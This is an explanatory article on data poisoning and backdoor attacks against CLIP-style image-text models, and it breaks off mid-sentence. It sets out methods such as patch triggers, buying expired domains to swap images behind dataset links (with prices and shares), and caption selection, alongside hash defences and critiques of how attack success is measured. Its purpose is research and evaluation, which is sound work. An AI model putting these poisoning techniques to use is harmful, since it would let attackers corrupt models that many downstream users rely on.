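# Evaluating data poisoning of CLIP-style image-text models at web-scale poison rates

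## How does a CLIP-style model learn, and what does it mean to poison one?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, trains two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar numerical representations. Here, "CLIP-style model" means any model that learns this way. Such a model can sort photographs into categories without being given labelled examples of them. It learns from image-caption pairs that its makers scrape from the web, often hundreds of millions of them, and nobody checks those pairs by hand. In data poisoning, an attacker takes advantage of this by planting pairs in the training data to control how the finished model treats certain images. Researchers have published such attacks, and defences against them, since 2021, mostly using models trained on a few million pairs. It is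 hard to judge whether their results carry over to web-scale training without knowing what the training procedure rewards.

### Two encoders and one loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. All embeddings have the same number of entries, and the training code scales each one to length one. The similarity of any image to any caption is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

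Training runs in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a caption, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are mismatches. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, falls when the real pairs grow more similar and the mismatches less so. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it as follows, with $I_j$ and $T_j$ for the embeddings of the j-th image and its caption and angle brackets for their similarity:

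$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand sum runs over the images. Each fraction in it is the probability that the model assigns to an image's own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand sum runs over the captions, and each fraction in it is the probability assigned to a caption's own image, out of all the images in the batch. People call the loss symmetric because it covers both directions. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. In CLIP, τ started at 0.07 and training adjusted it.

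Take an invented batch of three pairs, with τ = 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy and these similarities partway through training:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a parked car" | "a ripe banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| car photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| banana photo | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

For the dog photo, dividing the similarities by τ gives 3, 1 and 0, and their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The photo's own caption gets 20.1/23.8, or 84% of the probability, so the photo adds −log 0.84 = 0.17 to the loss. The car photo also adds 0.17, and the banana photo adds 0.09. The table is symmetric, so the captions add the same amounts as the photos, and the average is 0.14. A model that gave all three captions equal probability for every photo, and all three photos equal probability for every caption, would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

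### From the loss to a classifier

A model trained this way can classify images without category labels or further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step resembles a classification task in which every caption in the batch is a class with one example (their batches had 32,768). To classify images into the thousand ImageNet categories, the user replaces the batch's captions with a thousand of their own. They put each class name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a banana", embed the resulting sentences, and label a picture with the class whose sentence is most similar to it. Using the template raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5.

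A linear probe is the main alternative to zero-shot classification. The user discards the text encoder, runs labelled images through the frozen image encoder, and fits a linear classifier to the embeddings. Unlike zero-shot classification, a linear probe needs labels and tests the image encoder alone.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

*Targeted poisoning* aims to make a model mislabel one specific image. For example, to get a particular photograph of a dog labelled "basketball", an attacker plants pairs that all contain that photograph, each with a different caption about basketball. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of such attacks on CLIP-style models. Carlini and Terzis chose the image and the wrong class at random, trained 32 models, and counted how many assigned the image to that class.

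In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker teaches the model to associate a target class with a mark, called the *trigger*, that can be added to any image. Bansal and colleagues took 1,500 random images from CC3M (Conceptual Captions, a web dataset of about 3 million pairs), added a 16-by-16-pixel patch of random noise to each, and replaced their captions with ones like "a photo of a banana". A model trained on the altered dataset labelled 99.94% of ImageNet's validation photographs as bananas when they carried the patch. This percentage is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. For targeted poisoning, the term means the share of attempts in which the model gives the chosen image the chosen label.

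Without the patch, the same model classified 19.06% of the photographs correctly, which is its *clean accuracy*. This is normal for a model trained on CC3M alone, though far below the 59.6% that OpenAI's released CLIP reaches with the same type of image encoder. Clean accuracy should be reported with every success rate, because an attack that ruined the model would be easy to detect. A user who tried this model on ordinary photographs would have noticed nothing wrong.

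A trigger can also be a faint layer of noise over the whole picture or a slight warping of it. In the same experiments, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. But all these attacks leave visible mismatches in the training data, because they pair captions about bananas with pictures of other things. A *clean-label attack* avoids this by adding the trigger only to images whose true captions already name the target. Bansal and colleagues patched 1,500 images with "banana" in their captions and left the captions unchanged. This attack succeeded less often, 83.58% of the time.

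The *poison count* in these experiments is 1,500. The *poison rate* is that count divided by the size of the training set, which gives 1,500 in 3 million, or 0.05%. Both should be measured in image-caption pairs, because one image can have several captions. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, poisoned 25 images with five captions each, so their rate of 0.08% is based on 125 pairs. A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which training set it refers to. In a further test, Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's finished CLIP and trained it a little more on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the attack had a success rate of 94.6%. The poison rate was 0.3% of this fine-tuning set. Measured against the 400 million pairs used in the original pretraining, it would be under 0.0004%, which would make the attack appear to need a poison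 rate about 800 times lower than the one used.

### Why mispairing differs from mislabelling

In supervised learning, each training image has a class label from a fixed list. An attacker who labels a photo of a dog "banana" chooses the answer that training reinforces, because the model can only reduce its error on that example by mapping the image to that label. With a CLIP-style model, the attacker instead supplies an image paired with text, and training adjusts two encoders so that the pair fits better. Someone else later turns the embeddings into labels, using a method the attacker does not control.

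Suppose we replace the banana photo in the batch of three with a second dog photo that carries a patch, but keep the caption "a ripe banana". At first the encoder does not respond to the patch, so the new image has the same similarities as any other dog photo (0.3, 0.1 and 0). The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.93. Training can lower it again in two ways.

Training can lower the loss by moving either the image embedding or the text embedding. If the image encoder learns to treat the patch as a sign of bananas, the patched dog moves to where the banana photo used to be, the table looks as it did before, and the loss returns to 0.14. This is the result the attacker wants. Training can also shift the embedding of "a ripe banana" towards dogs. The caption then fits the patched dog at 0.3, but it also fits the ordinary dog in the batch at 0.3, so the loss gets stuck at about 0.59. In a batch with no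 other dog, the two routes could end with equally low losses, so the loss would not favour either one. The text route does the attacker little good because the model hasn't learned to associate the patch with bananas, and it still treats a patched car as a car.

Carlini and Terzis dealt with this by varying the captions. If one photograph of a dog appears with dozens of different sentences about basketball, the model can match them by moving either the one image embedding or dozens of sentence embeddings. They argued that moving the image embedding is easier, because clean pairs elsewhere in the data hold many of the sentence embeddings in place. In a backdoor attack, the images vary too and share only the trigger, so the easiest adjustment is to tie the trigger to the target class.

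Measurements on poisoned models fit this account. Bansal and colleagues found that adding the trigger to a photograph changes its embedding much more in a poisoned model than in a clean one. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was about 0.2 in the poisoned model and 0.8 in the clean model. Carlini and Terzis found that pairs of unrelated photographs, which normally have a similarity near 0.1, had a similarity of 0.78 when both carried the trigger. The linear probe gives more direct evidence because it does not use the text encoder. A probe that Bansal and colleagues trained on clean labelled images still classified 89.81% of triggered images as bananas, so in that model the backdoor was in the image encoder.

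The text encoder can also learn the poisoned association. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on poisoned pairs that matched texts about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, then searched a set of test images with new sheep texts and recorded the rank of the first aeroplane. Its average rank was 48th before fine-tuning. It rose to about 2nd when both encoders were trained, 3rd when the text encoder was frozen, and between 3rd and 4th when the image encoder was frozen. Image embeddings shifted more than text embeddings overall, but training either encoder alone produced most of the effect. The attack had no trigger and linked a whole class of texts to one class of images, so it favoured changes to the image encoder less than a patch trigger does.

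An attacker may also target text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) planted trigger words and sentences in captions so that any search query containing the trigger would return images of the attacker's class. In the best case, the top result was the attacker's choice 98.68% of the time. Most of the literature and most defences concern triggers in images, so a low success rate for an image patch is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is to poisoned text.

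### Three kinds of attacker

Papers in this field use the word "attack" for situations that have little in common beyond the outcome.

Some papers assume an outsider who gets pairs into the *pretraining* data, typically by putting them on the web for the scraper to collect, but who cannot control the training run. They differ on what else the attacker knows and controls. Yao and colleagues let the attacker plant between 1 and 10,000 samples, with no knowledge of the model and no guarantee that the scraper will collect any of them. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) assumes the attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings. Carlini and Terzis let the attacker choose both the image and the caption, whereas the attacker in Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets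 is Practical*, can replace the image behind a link but must keep the caption already in the dataset's index. That is a real handicap, because the argument above relies heavily on choosing captions.

Other experiments poison the *fine-tuning* data, the smaller set used to adapt a trained model to a particular purpose. Yang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's released CLIP. Because the set is small, a modest number of poisoned pairs makes up a large share of it. The model has also already learned what sheep and aeroplanes look like, and the poison has to overwrite that.

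The most powerful attacker *publishes a tampered model* and waits for people to download it. *BadEncoder* (2021) introduced this attack for pretrained image encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, and showed that classifiers users later build on the encoder inherit the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026) explicitly assumes the same kind of attacker, with complete control over the data, the parameters and every training update. The fine-tuned CLIP of Bansal and colleagues also belongs here, despite its poisoned data, because in their scenario the attacker fine-tunes the model and then republishes it. A poison rate hardly constrains this attacker, who can use as many poisoned pairs as they like.

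A "web-scale poison rate" is the share of a web-scale pretraining dataset that an outsider could plausibly supply. Carlini and colleagues use "web-scale" for datasets with up to billions of samples from the internet, too many for anyone to curate. The recurring figures, 0.01% for backdoors and 0.0001% for targeted poisoning, come from Carlini and Terzis. They chose this range because, at the rates earlier attacks on supervised models needed, an attacker would have had to alter about a million images in CLIP's training set, which they considered unrealistic. But they ran their experiments on datasets of only 3 million and 15 million pairs. A rate of 0.01% is 300 pairs in the smaller dataset, CC3M, compared with 40,000 in the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP.

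## Could an outsider control enough of a web-scale dataset?

Buying expired domains is a more reliable way for an outsider to control part of a dataset than posting 40,000 captioned pictures on the web, which the dataset's makers may never collect. The large public image-text datasets usually contain links to images rather than the images themselves. Anyone can search those links for expired domains, buy them, and control what future users of the dataset download from them.

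### Why the datasets are lists of links

The image-text pairs come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a dataset's curators search the archived pages for images and extract each one's address and alt text, the description that a web page attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. They download the images, filter the pairs, and publish the addresses and alt text without the images. Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons. The images behind LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion pairs from the nonprofit LAION, take up several hundred terabytes. When LAION-5B came under scrutiny for links to illegal material, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets offer only links.

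Everyone who trains on such a dataset therefore has to fetch the images again, often years after the curators did. DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pairs released in April 2023, draws on web archives from 2014 to 2022 (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). Before the images are fetched again, a website's owner can replace or delete one while its caption in the list stays the same. Such changes are common and mostly innocent. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with what the same links returned in August 2022. About 183 million of the 408 million had changed enough for their CLIP embeddings to differ slightly (a cosine similarity below 0.99). They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

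### Buying expired domains

An attacker can exploit this gap through what Carlini and colleagues call *split-view poisoning*, in which people who download the dataset receive a different image from the one the curator saw at the same address. The study concentrates on expired domain names. When an owner stops paying the yearly fee for a domain, anyone can register it and serve any image from the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions, but does not need to guess when people will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase fetches the new images.

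The study covered seven datasets of captioned web images (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M, COYO-700M and the three parts of LAION-5B) and three older face datasets. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain from two data centres and counted it as expired only if all four lookups found no record. Among the captioned datasets, expired domains accounted for between 0.29% of the images (in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B) and 1.51% (in COYO-700M). In the oldest face dataset, from 2010, the figure was 6.48%. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of the domains collected first had already expired when it was released. On that day, $10,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.15% of its images.

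To estimate the cost, the researchers kept only the expired domains that a registrar listed for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. At August 2022 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is more than 600 images per dollar. The study's text gives the same price for all ten datasets, but the caption of its cost graph says only that the price is "often" that low. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) misquotes the study's price as $10. Larger shares cost disproportionately more, because the domains with the most images per dollar are bought first. In LAION-400M, $10,000 would have bought at least 0.06% of the images, roughly six times as many for 167 times the money.

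Buying domains would achieve nothing if everyone already had a copy of the images. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests for six months from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data.

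About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted an IP address as having downloaded a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's links on their domains, including at least one on each of the six. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for the dataset's images. By this measure, people downloaded CC12M at least 33 times a month, CC3M at least 29 times and LAION-400M at least 10 times. Downloads of all ten datasets totaled more than 800 in six months. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or fetched only a subset, as most people do with the billion-image lists.

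### From rates to counts

The table converts the two poison rates that recur in this literature into numbers of image-text pairs. The last column shows how many images an attacker with $10,000 could have controlled in August 2022, calculated from the shares that Carlini and colleagues report as minimums. Re-LAION-5B is a 2024 reissue of LAION-5B.

| Dataset | Pairs | 0.0001% | 0.01% | Images controllable for $10,000 |
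|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 300 | 3,300 (0.11%) |
| CC12M | 12 million | 12 | 1,200 | 18,000 (0.15%) |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 400 | 40,000 | 240,000 (0.06%) |
| COYO-700M | 750 million | 750 | 75,000 | 1.1 million (0.15%) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2,300 | 230,000 | 460,000 (0.02%) |
| Re-LAION-5B | 5.5 billion | 5,500 | 550,000 | not surveyed |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 12,800 | 1.28 million | not surveyed |

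By buying domains, an outsider could plausibly control 300 images in CC3M or 40,000 in LAION-400M for anyone who downloads the dataset without integrity checks. The figure of 1.28 million for CommonPool is a guess by analogy with LAION-5B, which comes from the same web archive. Spending $10,000 on each of LAION-5B's three parts would have secured about 1.5 million images, so the guess is not absurd. But CommonPool appeared after the survey, and its makers included a safeguard against this attack.

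An attacker who controls 40,000 images may also be unable to plant 40,000 useful pairs, because the captions are fixed. To poison 0.01% of LAION-400M with a backdoor for "banana", the attacker would need 40,000 images with captions about bananas, all on domains that are for sale. The survey counted images regardless of their captions, so it does not establish that any single class has that many.

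### A model trained on swapped images

Carlini and colleagues tested whether targeted poisoning works when the captions are fixed. They picked ten ImageNet classes whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, keeping the total price of the domains for all ten within $1,000. For each class, they chose one unrelated picture and used it to replace the original image in 1,000 pairs whose captions named the class, working in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on the altered dataset gave six of the ten pictures the intended wrong label.

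In the same training run, the researchers also tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures. The filter comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and uses CLIP embeddings to block sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. They paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe, and the filter then wrongly flagged nine of the ten. The pairs for each target made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and those for all the run's 20 targets made up 0.005%.

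This is direct but limited evidence that poisoning can work on 400 million pairs when the attacker can't control the captions. The researchers trained only one model. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 80% even if the ten classes were typical, but the researchers chose those classes because they had plenty of captions. They did not test a trigger, so the experiment provides little evidence about backdoors at this scale. The survey shows that an outsider could have controlled the links, and the training run shows what such control might achieve, but the researchers swapped the images on their own machines instead of passing altered images through a real download into a trained model.

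### Hashes and the data they cost

The standard countermeasure is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The curators publish the hash of each image, and the download tool discards any image whose hash does not match. This prevents split-view poisoning if the curators hashed the image before the attacker took over its address and users run the check. Two of the face datasets already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one per dataset could verify them.

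The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M, published SHA-256 hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. CommonPool was released with SHA-256 hashes, and *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes them as a safeguard against data poisoning.

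Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted the paper. The researchers' reply is more convincing, because integrity checks can't protect datasets that are released without them.

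Hash checking discards many images that nobody has tampered with, so people have a reason to leave it off. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. Websites routinely resize and re-encode their pictures, and any such change makes an exact hash check fail, just as tampering would. Enforcing the hashes would have thrown away 62% of the images that were still available. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because, the researchers say, many users prefer a more accurate model to a secure one.

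More recent evidence from documents is consistent with this. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which introduces a dataset of German academic web pages and PDFs, tested in August 2026 how much of the dataset a user could still recover from the original links. Of the PDFs that downloaded successfully, 56% were identical to the archived file. These identical files made up 23% of all PDFs in the sample. The rate for images may be higher or lower, since websites have less reason to re-encode PDFs than images but may move or delete PDFs just as readily.

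A perceptual hash, which COYO-700M uses, stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so it would save most of the lost data. But it offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can craft a different image with the same hash. Curators can avoid the problem altogether by hosting the images themselves, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does for about 12 million pictures. This is legally simple only because the pictures are in the public domain.

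### Open and company datasets in 2025 and 2026

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. It released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs in August 2024. Removing those links did not fix the problem of expired domains elsewhere in the list. LAION (2024) reports that it had computed hashes for the original images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study by Carlini and colleagues, and later used them to find the illegal material. Users who compare their downloads with these hashes can also reject any image that has changed since then.

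Researchers still download from these lists. Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including half a million in October 2024 alone, though these figures count downloads of the published tables, not the images. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) generated new captions for about 325.5 million images from DataComp links, which may also break up poisoned pairs. Smaller projects also distribute data as links. *Theia* (2026) had to rebuild part of a disaster-image dataset from links, many of which were dead.

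Detecting a replaced image requires checking its hash, not just whether its link works. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 pairs from a Re-LAION list and first confirmed that each address still responded, a test that an attacker's server would pass. The prices and shares from 2022 may no longer hold, since some of the domains will have been bought by now. But more domains will probably expire as an unchanged list ages, because the older datasets in the survey generally had more of their images on expired domains.

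Company datasets are harder to assess. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP, and by 2022 Google had used 6.6 billion for a similar model, BASIC. Hong and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose what they train on. Some have used public lists. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were all trained on subsets of LAION-5B. If a company builds its own list and keeps it private, an attacker cannot look up which domains on it have lapsed, and can only publish pictures and hope that a crawler collects them.

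## How should zero-shot attack success be measured?

A poisoning attack succeeds only if the trained model mislabels the attacker's target images. Researchers usually report this as a single percentage, the attack success rate, but they compute it in different ways. Some of these differences hardly affect the rate, while others can change it by tens of percentage points.

### The formula

For a backdoor, write $x\oplus b$ for an image $x$ with the trigger $b$ added, $t$ for the target class, and $D$ for the test images whose true class is not $t$. The success rate is

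$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x\oplus b)=t\right],\qquad \hat y(x)=\underset{c\in C}{\arg\max}\ \langle f(x),w_c\rangle$$

Zero-shot classification compares the image's embedding $f(x)$ with the text embedding $w_c$ of each class $c$ in the list $C$. A triggered image scores 1 if the model gives it the target label and 0 otherwise.

Bansal and colleagues use this formula for their results, but earlier in the same paper they define the rate over all triggered images, including photographs of real bananas. The difference is trivial on ImageNet, where the validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the bananas are 50 out of 50,000 and can add at most 0.1 percentage points. It would matter with ten classes of equal size, because a model without any backdoor would score 9% if it labeled 90% of the target-class images correctly with or without the trigger.

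*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) defines the rate more loosely, as "the accuracy of making incorrect predictions on poisoned datasets". Taken literally, this counts every wrong label as a success, so a clean model trained on CC3M, which gets about 19% of ImageNet right, would score about 81%. The paper's experiments used OpenAI's far more accurate CLIP models, and the researchers may well have computed the usual rate, but the definition doesn't make clear whether they did.

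### What the model would have done anyway

A success rate counts every triggered image that ends up in the target class as a success for the poison, even if the image would have ended up there anyway. Two baselines can correct for this.

The first is a clean model, trained the same way on the same data without the poison and tested on the same triggered images. For an arbitrary patch, its attack success rate is close to zero. Bansal and colleagues measured 0% on OpenAI's released CLIP, and *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports 0% for a clean CC3M model. The clean and poisoned models need to be checked for differences other than the poison. In the 2025 study, the clean model had an accuracy of 19.60%, while the poisoned one had an accuracy of only 9.60% and an attack success rate of 78%. The poisoned models of Bansal and colleagues kept an accuracy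 near 19%, so the two models in the 2025 study probably differed in more than the poison.

The baseline matters much more for an optimised trigger, because an optimised pattern can push images towards a class even in an unpoisoned model. Huang and colleagues searched for patterns that would make their CC3M model match pictures to "a photo of great white shark". They had planted no backdoor for that caption, but the two patterns they found succeeded 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. If an optimised trigger succeeds 60% of the time on a poisoned model and 45% on its clean counterpart, the poison accounts for 15 percentage points.

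Huang and colleagues ran the shark test to support a different claim, that CC3M contains a natural backdoor. They had found 798 near-identical birthday-cake pictures there, all with the same caption. A trigger they recovered for this caption succeeded on 92.38% of ImageNet images with their own model, and a similar one on 98.92% with a public model trained on CC12M. They take the gap between these rates and the shark results as evidence of a backdoor. But they started the search for the cake trigger from one of the cake pictures, and the searches for shark triggers from random values. The model may label a photograph "birthday cake" simply because the trigger pasted over it looks like a cake. A fairer comparison would start the shark search from a picture of a shark.

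The second baseline is the poisoned model's performance on images without the trigger. Poisoning can make a model overuse the target label on ordinary photographs, and a model that gave every image that label would have a perfect success rate. One can correct for this by subtracting from the success rate the share of untriggered non-target images that already get the target label. A cleaner method is to exclude those images and count how many of the rest change to the target label when the trigger is added, since this measures the trigger's effect on each image separately.

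### The class list and the prompts

A zero-shot model can only answer with a class on its list, so an attack's measured success depends on whether the list includes the target class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors, deals with prompt-tuned models, whose users learn part of the prompt from labelled images instead of writing it all in words. The researchers tuned the prompts on some classes of each dataset and tested on others. Because the attacker's target was one of the tuning classes, the researchers had to add it to the test list, or the success rate would have been zero however strong the backdoor was.

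The success rate also depends on the number of classes in the list. If "banana" beats 999 other classes for a given image, it also beats any nine of them, so adding classes can only lower the success rate on a fixed set of images or leave it unchanged. A rate measured on ten classes is therefore not comparable with one measured on ImageNet's thousand. An outsider who poisons pretraining data also cannot choose the list. If a user sorts dog photographs by breed, a banana backdoor cannot produce its target label, though the trigger may still cause wrong answers. Those errors would lower accuracy on triggered images, which the usual success rate does not measure.

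Each class embedding $w_c$ also depends on the wording of the prompt. It may come from one sentence or from the average over CLIP's 80 templates. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) compared several kinds of prompt on the same attacked models. The standard class templates gave the highest clean accuracy and the highest attack success. Descriptions of each class lowered attack success by varying amounts and slightly reduced accuracy. Deliberately disturbed descriptions generally lowered attack success a great deal but gave the worst accuracy. A reported success rate therefore depends partly on the evaluator's wording.

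This dependence becomes a problem when the poisoned captions reuse the evaluation prompts. Bansal and colleagues captioned their poisoned images with sentences like "a photo of a banana" and described the class the same way at test time. *Neural Antidote* (2025), a study of removing backdoors from CLIP, drew its poisoned captions at random from the 80 templates. Training on such pairs raises the similarity between the trigger and the sentences used in the evaluation, so the measured success rate may overstate how well the attack works with other prompts.

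Carlini and Terzis avoided the overlap between poison captions and evaluation prompts in their backdoor experiments by taking captions about the target from the training data. For targeted poisoning they tried both these captions and CLIP's prompts, and they say that using the prompts assumes the attacker has extra knowledge. An attacker who replaces images behind existing links cannot choose the captions, so results with CLIP's prompts probably overstate what that attacker could do. Researchers could easily measure the size of this effect by evaluating the same poisoned model twice, once with the prompts that appear in the poison and once with prompts that do not.

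### Where the trigger goes

For their main backdoor results, Carlini and Terzis put the patch in the upper left corner of every image, in both training and testing. Bansal and colleagues placed it randomly. The choice matters most when there is little poison. With 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M, Carlini and Terzis found that a patch in a fixed corner produced a backdoor, but it weakened when the test patches appeared elsewhere. Random placement with the same number of pairs produced almost no backdoor. Above about 300 pairs, random placement gave the stronger backdoor, which worked equally well wherever the patch appeared at test time. A success rate measured only with the patch in its training position can therefore overstate how well a weak backdoor would work on photographs with the patch elsewhere.

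Papers should also report whether they add the trigger before or after resizing. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square. Carlini and Terzis give their patch size relative to this square, where 16 by 16 pixels covers about half a percent of the area. But an attacker who publishes an image on the web has to add the patch before preprocessing. If the image's shorter side is 900 pixels, a 16-pixel patch shrinks to about 4 pixels, which was the smallest size at which Carlini and Terzis's attack began to work (2-pixel patches failed).

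Cropping can remove the patch. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to 299 by 224, and the crop then cuts about 37 pixels from the left and right. A 16-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the original would shrink to about 10 pixels and be cut off entirely. Yao and colleagues make a related argument for text triggers, which survive collection intact, whereas compression and cropping can spoil a pixel pattern.

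### One fruit, many studies

Bansal and colleagues used "banana" as the target in all their backdoor experiments. Huang and colleagues chose it because it is an ImageNet class and appears often in CC3M. *Neural Antidote* kept it to match earlier work. Sharing a target makes the studies easier to compare, but it leaves open whether their results hold for other classes.

"Banana" may not be a typical target class. Yao and colleagues searched a million captions for sentences about each ImageNet class and found fewer than 30 for more than half of the classes, whereas "banana" has plenty. If clean captions hold the text embeddings in place, a common class should make it easier for an attacker to move the image encoder, and a rare class might behave differently. Yao and colleagues did not settle this either, because their backdoor experiments also used a single target class, "boat".

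The choice of target class can decide whether an attack works at all. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tested backdoors on models that learn from images alone. Two of the attacks, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, failed when the target was "truck". Both rely on the target class being absent from the training images, but these included many clean trucks, which interfered with the link between trigger and class. The result does not transfer directly to CLIP-style models, where captions link the trigger to the class, but it does show that success on one conveniently chosen class is weak evidence of success on others.

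A study of pretraining attacks should draw several targets at random, preferably from both common and rare classes, and report the result for each one separately. An average would hide the difference between an attack that works moderately well on all classes and one that works perfectly on half of them.

### Images the model gets wrong anyway

Models trained on CC3M usually classify only 15 to 20% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The accuracy Huang and colleagues obtained was near the lower end, partly because expired links had left them with 2.3 million of the dataset's pairs. The model therefore already mislabels more than 80% of the images used to calculate the attack success rate. Users are more likely to care about an attack that changes a correct label than one that replaces one wrong label with another.

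Restricting $D$ to images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger measures the second directly. For a very strong attack, this makes no practical difference. Bansal and colleagues report a 99.94% success rate, which is about 30 failures among 49,950 images. Even if the model classified all 30 correctly without the trigger, the restricted rate would exceed 99.6%.

The restricted rate is very uncertain for a weakened backdoor. After Bansal and colleagues applied their own defence, which fine-tunes the model on clean pairs, the attack success rate fell to 10.46% and clean accuracy was 18.10%. These percentages correspond to about 5,200 successes and 9,000 correctly classified photographs. The restricted rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the successes were among the correctly classified photographs, to 58%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but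 the published figures do not narrow the range. Computing the restricted rate would have required no further training.

### How many models?

A success rate from ImageNet rests on nearly 50,000 images, which makes it look very precise. If a model's true rate is 50%, chance variation in the choice of images gives a standard error of only 0.22 points. But that precision concerns one trained model. A second model with the same poison would start from different random weights and see the pairs in a different order, and it might learn the backdoor much better or worse. If researchers train $M$ models and test each on $n$ images, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

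$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Mn}$$

where $p$ is the average rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rate between training runs. With 50,000 images the second term is negligible. If runs differ by 10 points, a single model gives an estimate with a standard error of about 10 points, and no number of extra test images will reduce it. Halving the error takes four models.

Training runs can differ by far more than that. Carlini and Terzis found that a small image encoder with 5 million parameters sometimes learned the backdoor thoroughly and sometimes barely at all under identical settings. Larger encoders were more consistent. For their main backdoor results, they trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, using roughly 100 GPU-hours per model and about 10,000 in all. Few others have used as much compute. Huang and colleagues allot 1,800 GPU-hours to nine attacks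 on two kinds of image encoder, enough for one model per combination at about 100 hours each. In their results, a trigger that warps the image succeeded 83.8% of the time with a ResNet-50 and 12.2% with a vision transformer. One run of each is not enough to determine how much of that gap is due to the architecture.

Targeted poisoning makes the problem more obvious, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. Huang and colleagues tested one randomly chosen image per model, so their rate could only be 100% or 0%. An exact binomial interval shows how little such counts establish. It contains every true rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or surprisingly low, with a 2.5% limit on each side. For 0 successes in 16 attempts, the upper end is the rate $p$ at which sixteen failures in a row have a probability of 2.5%:

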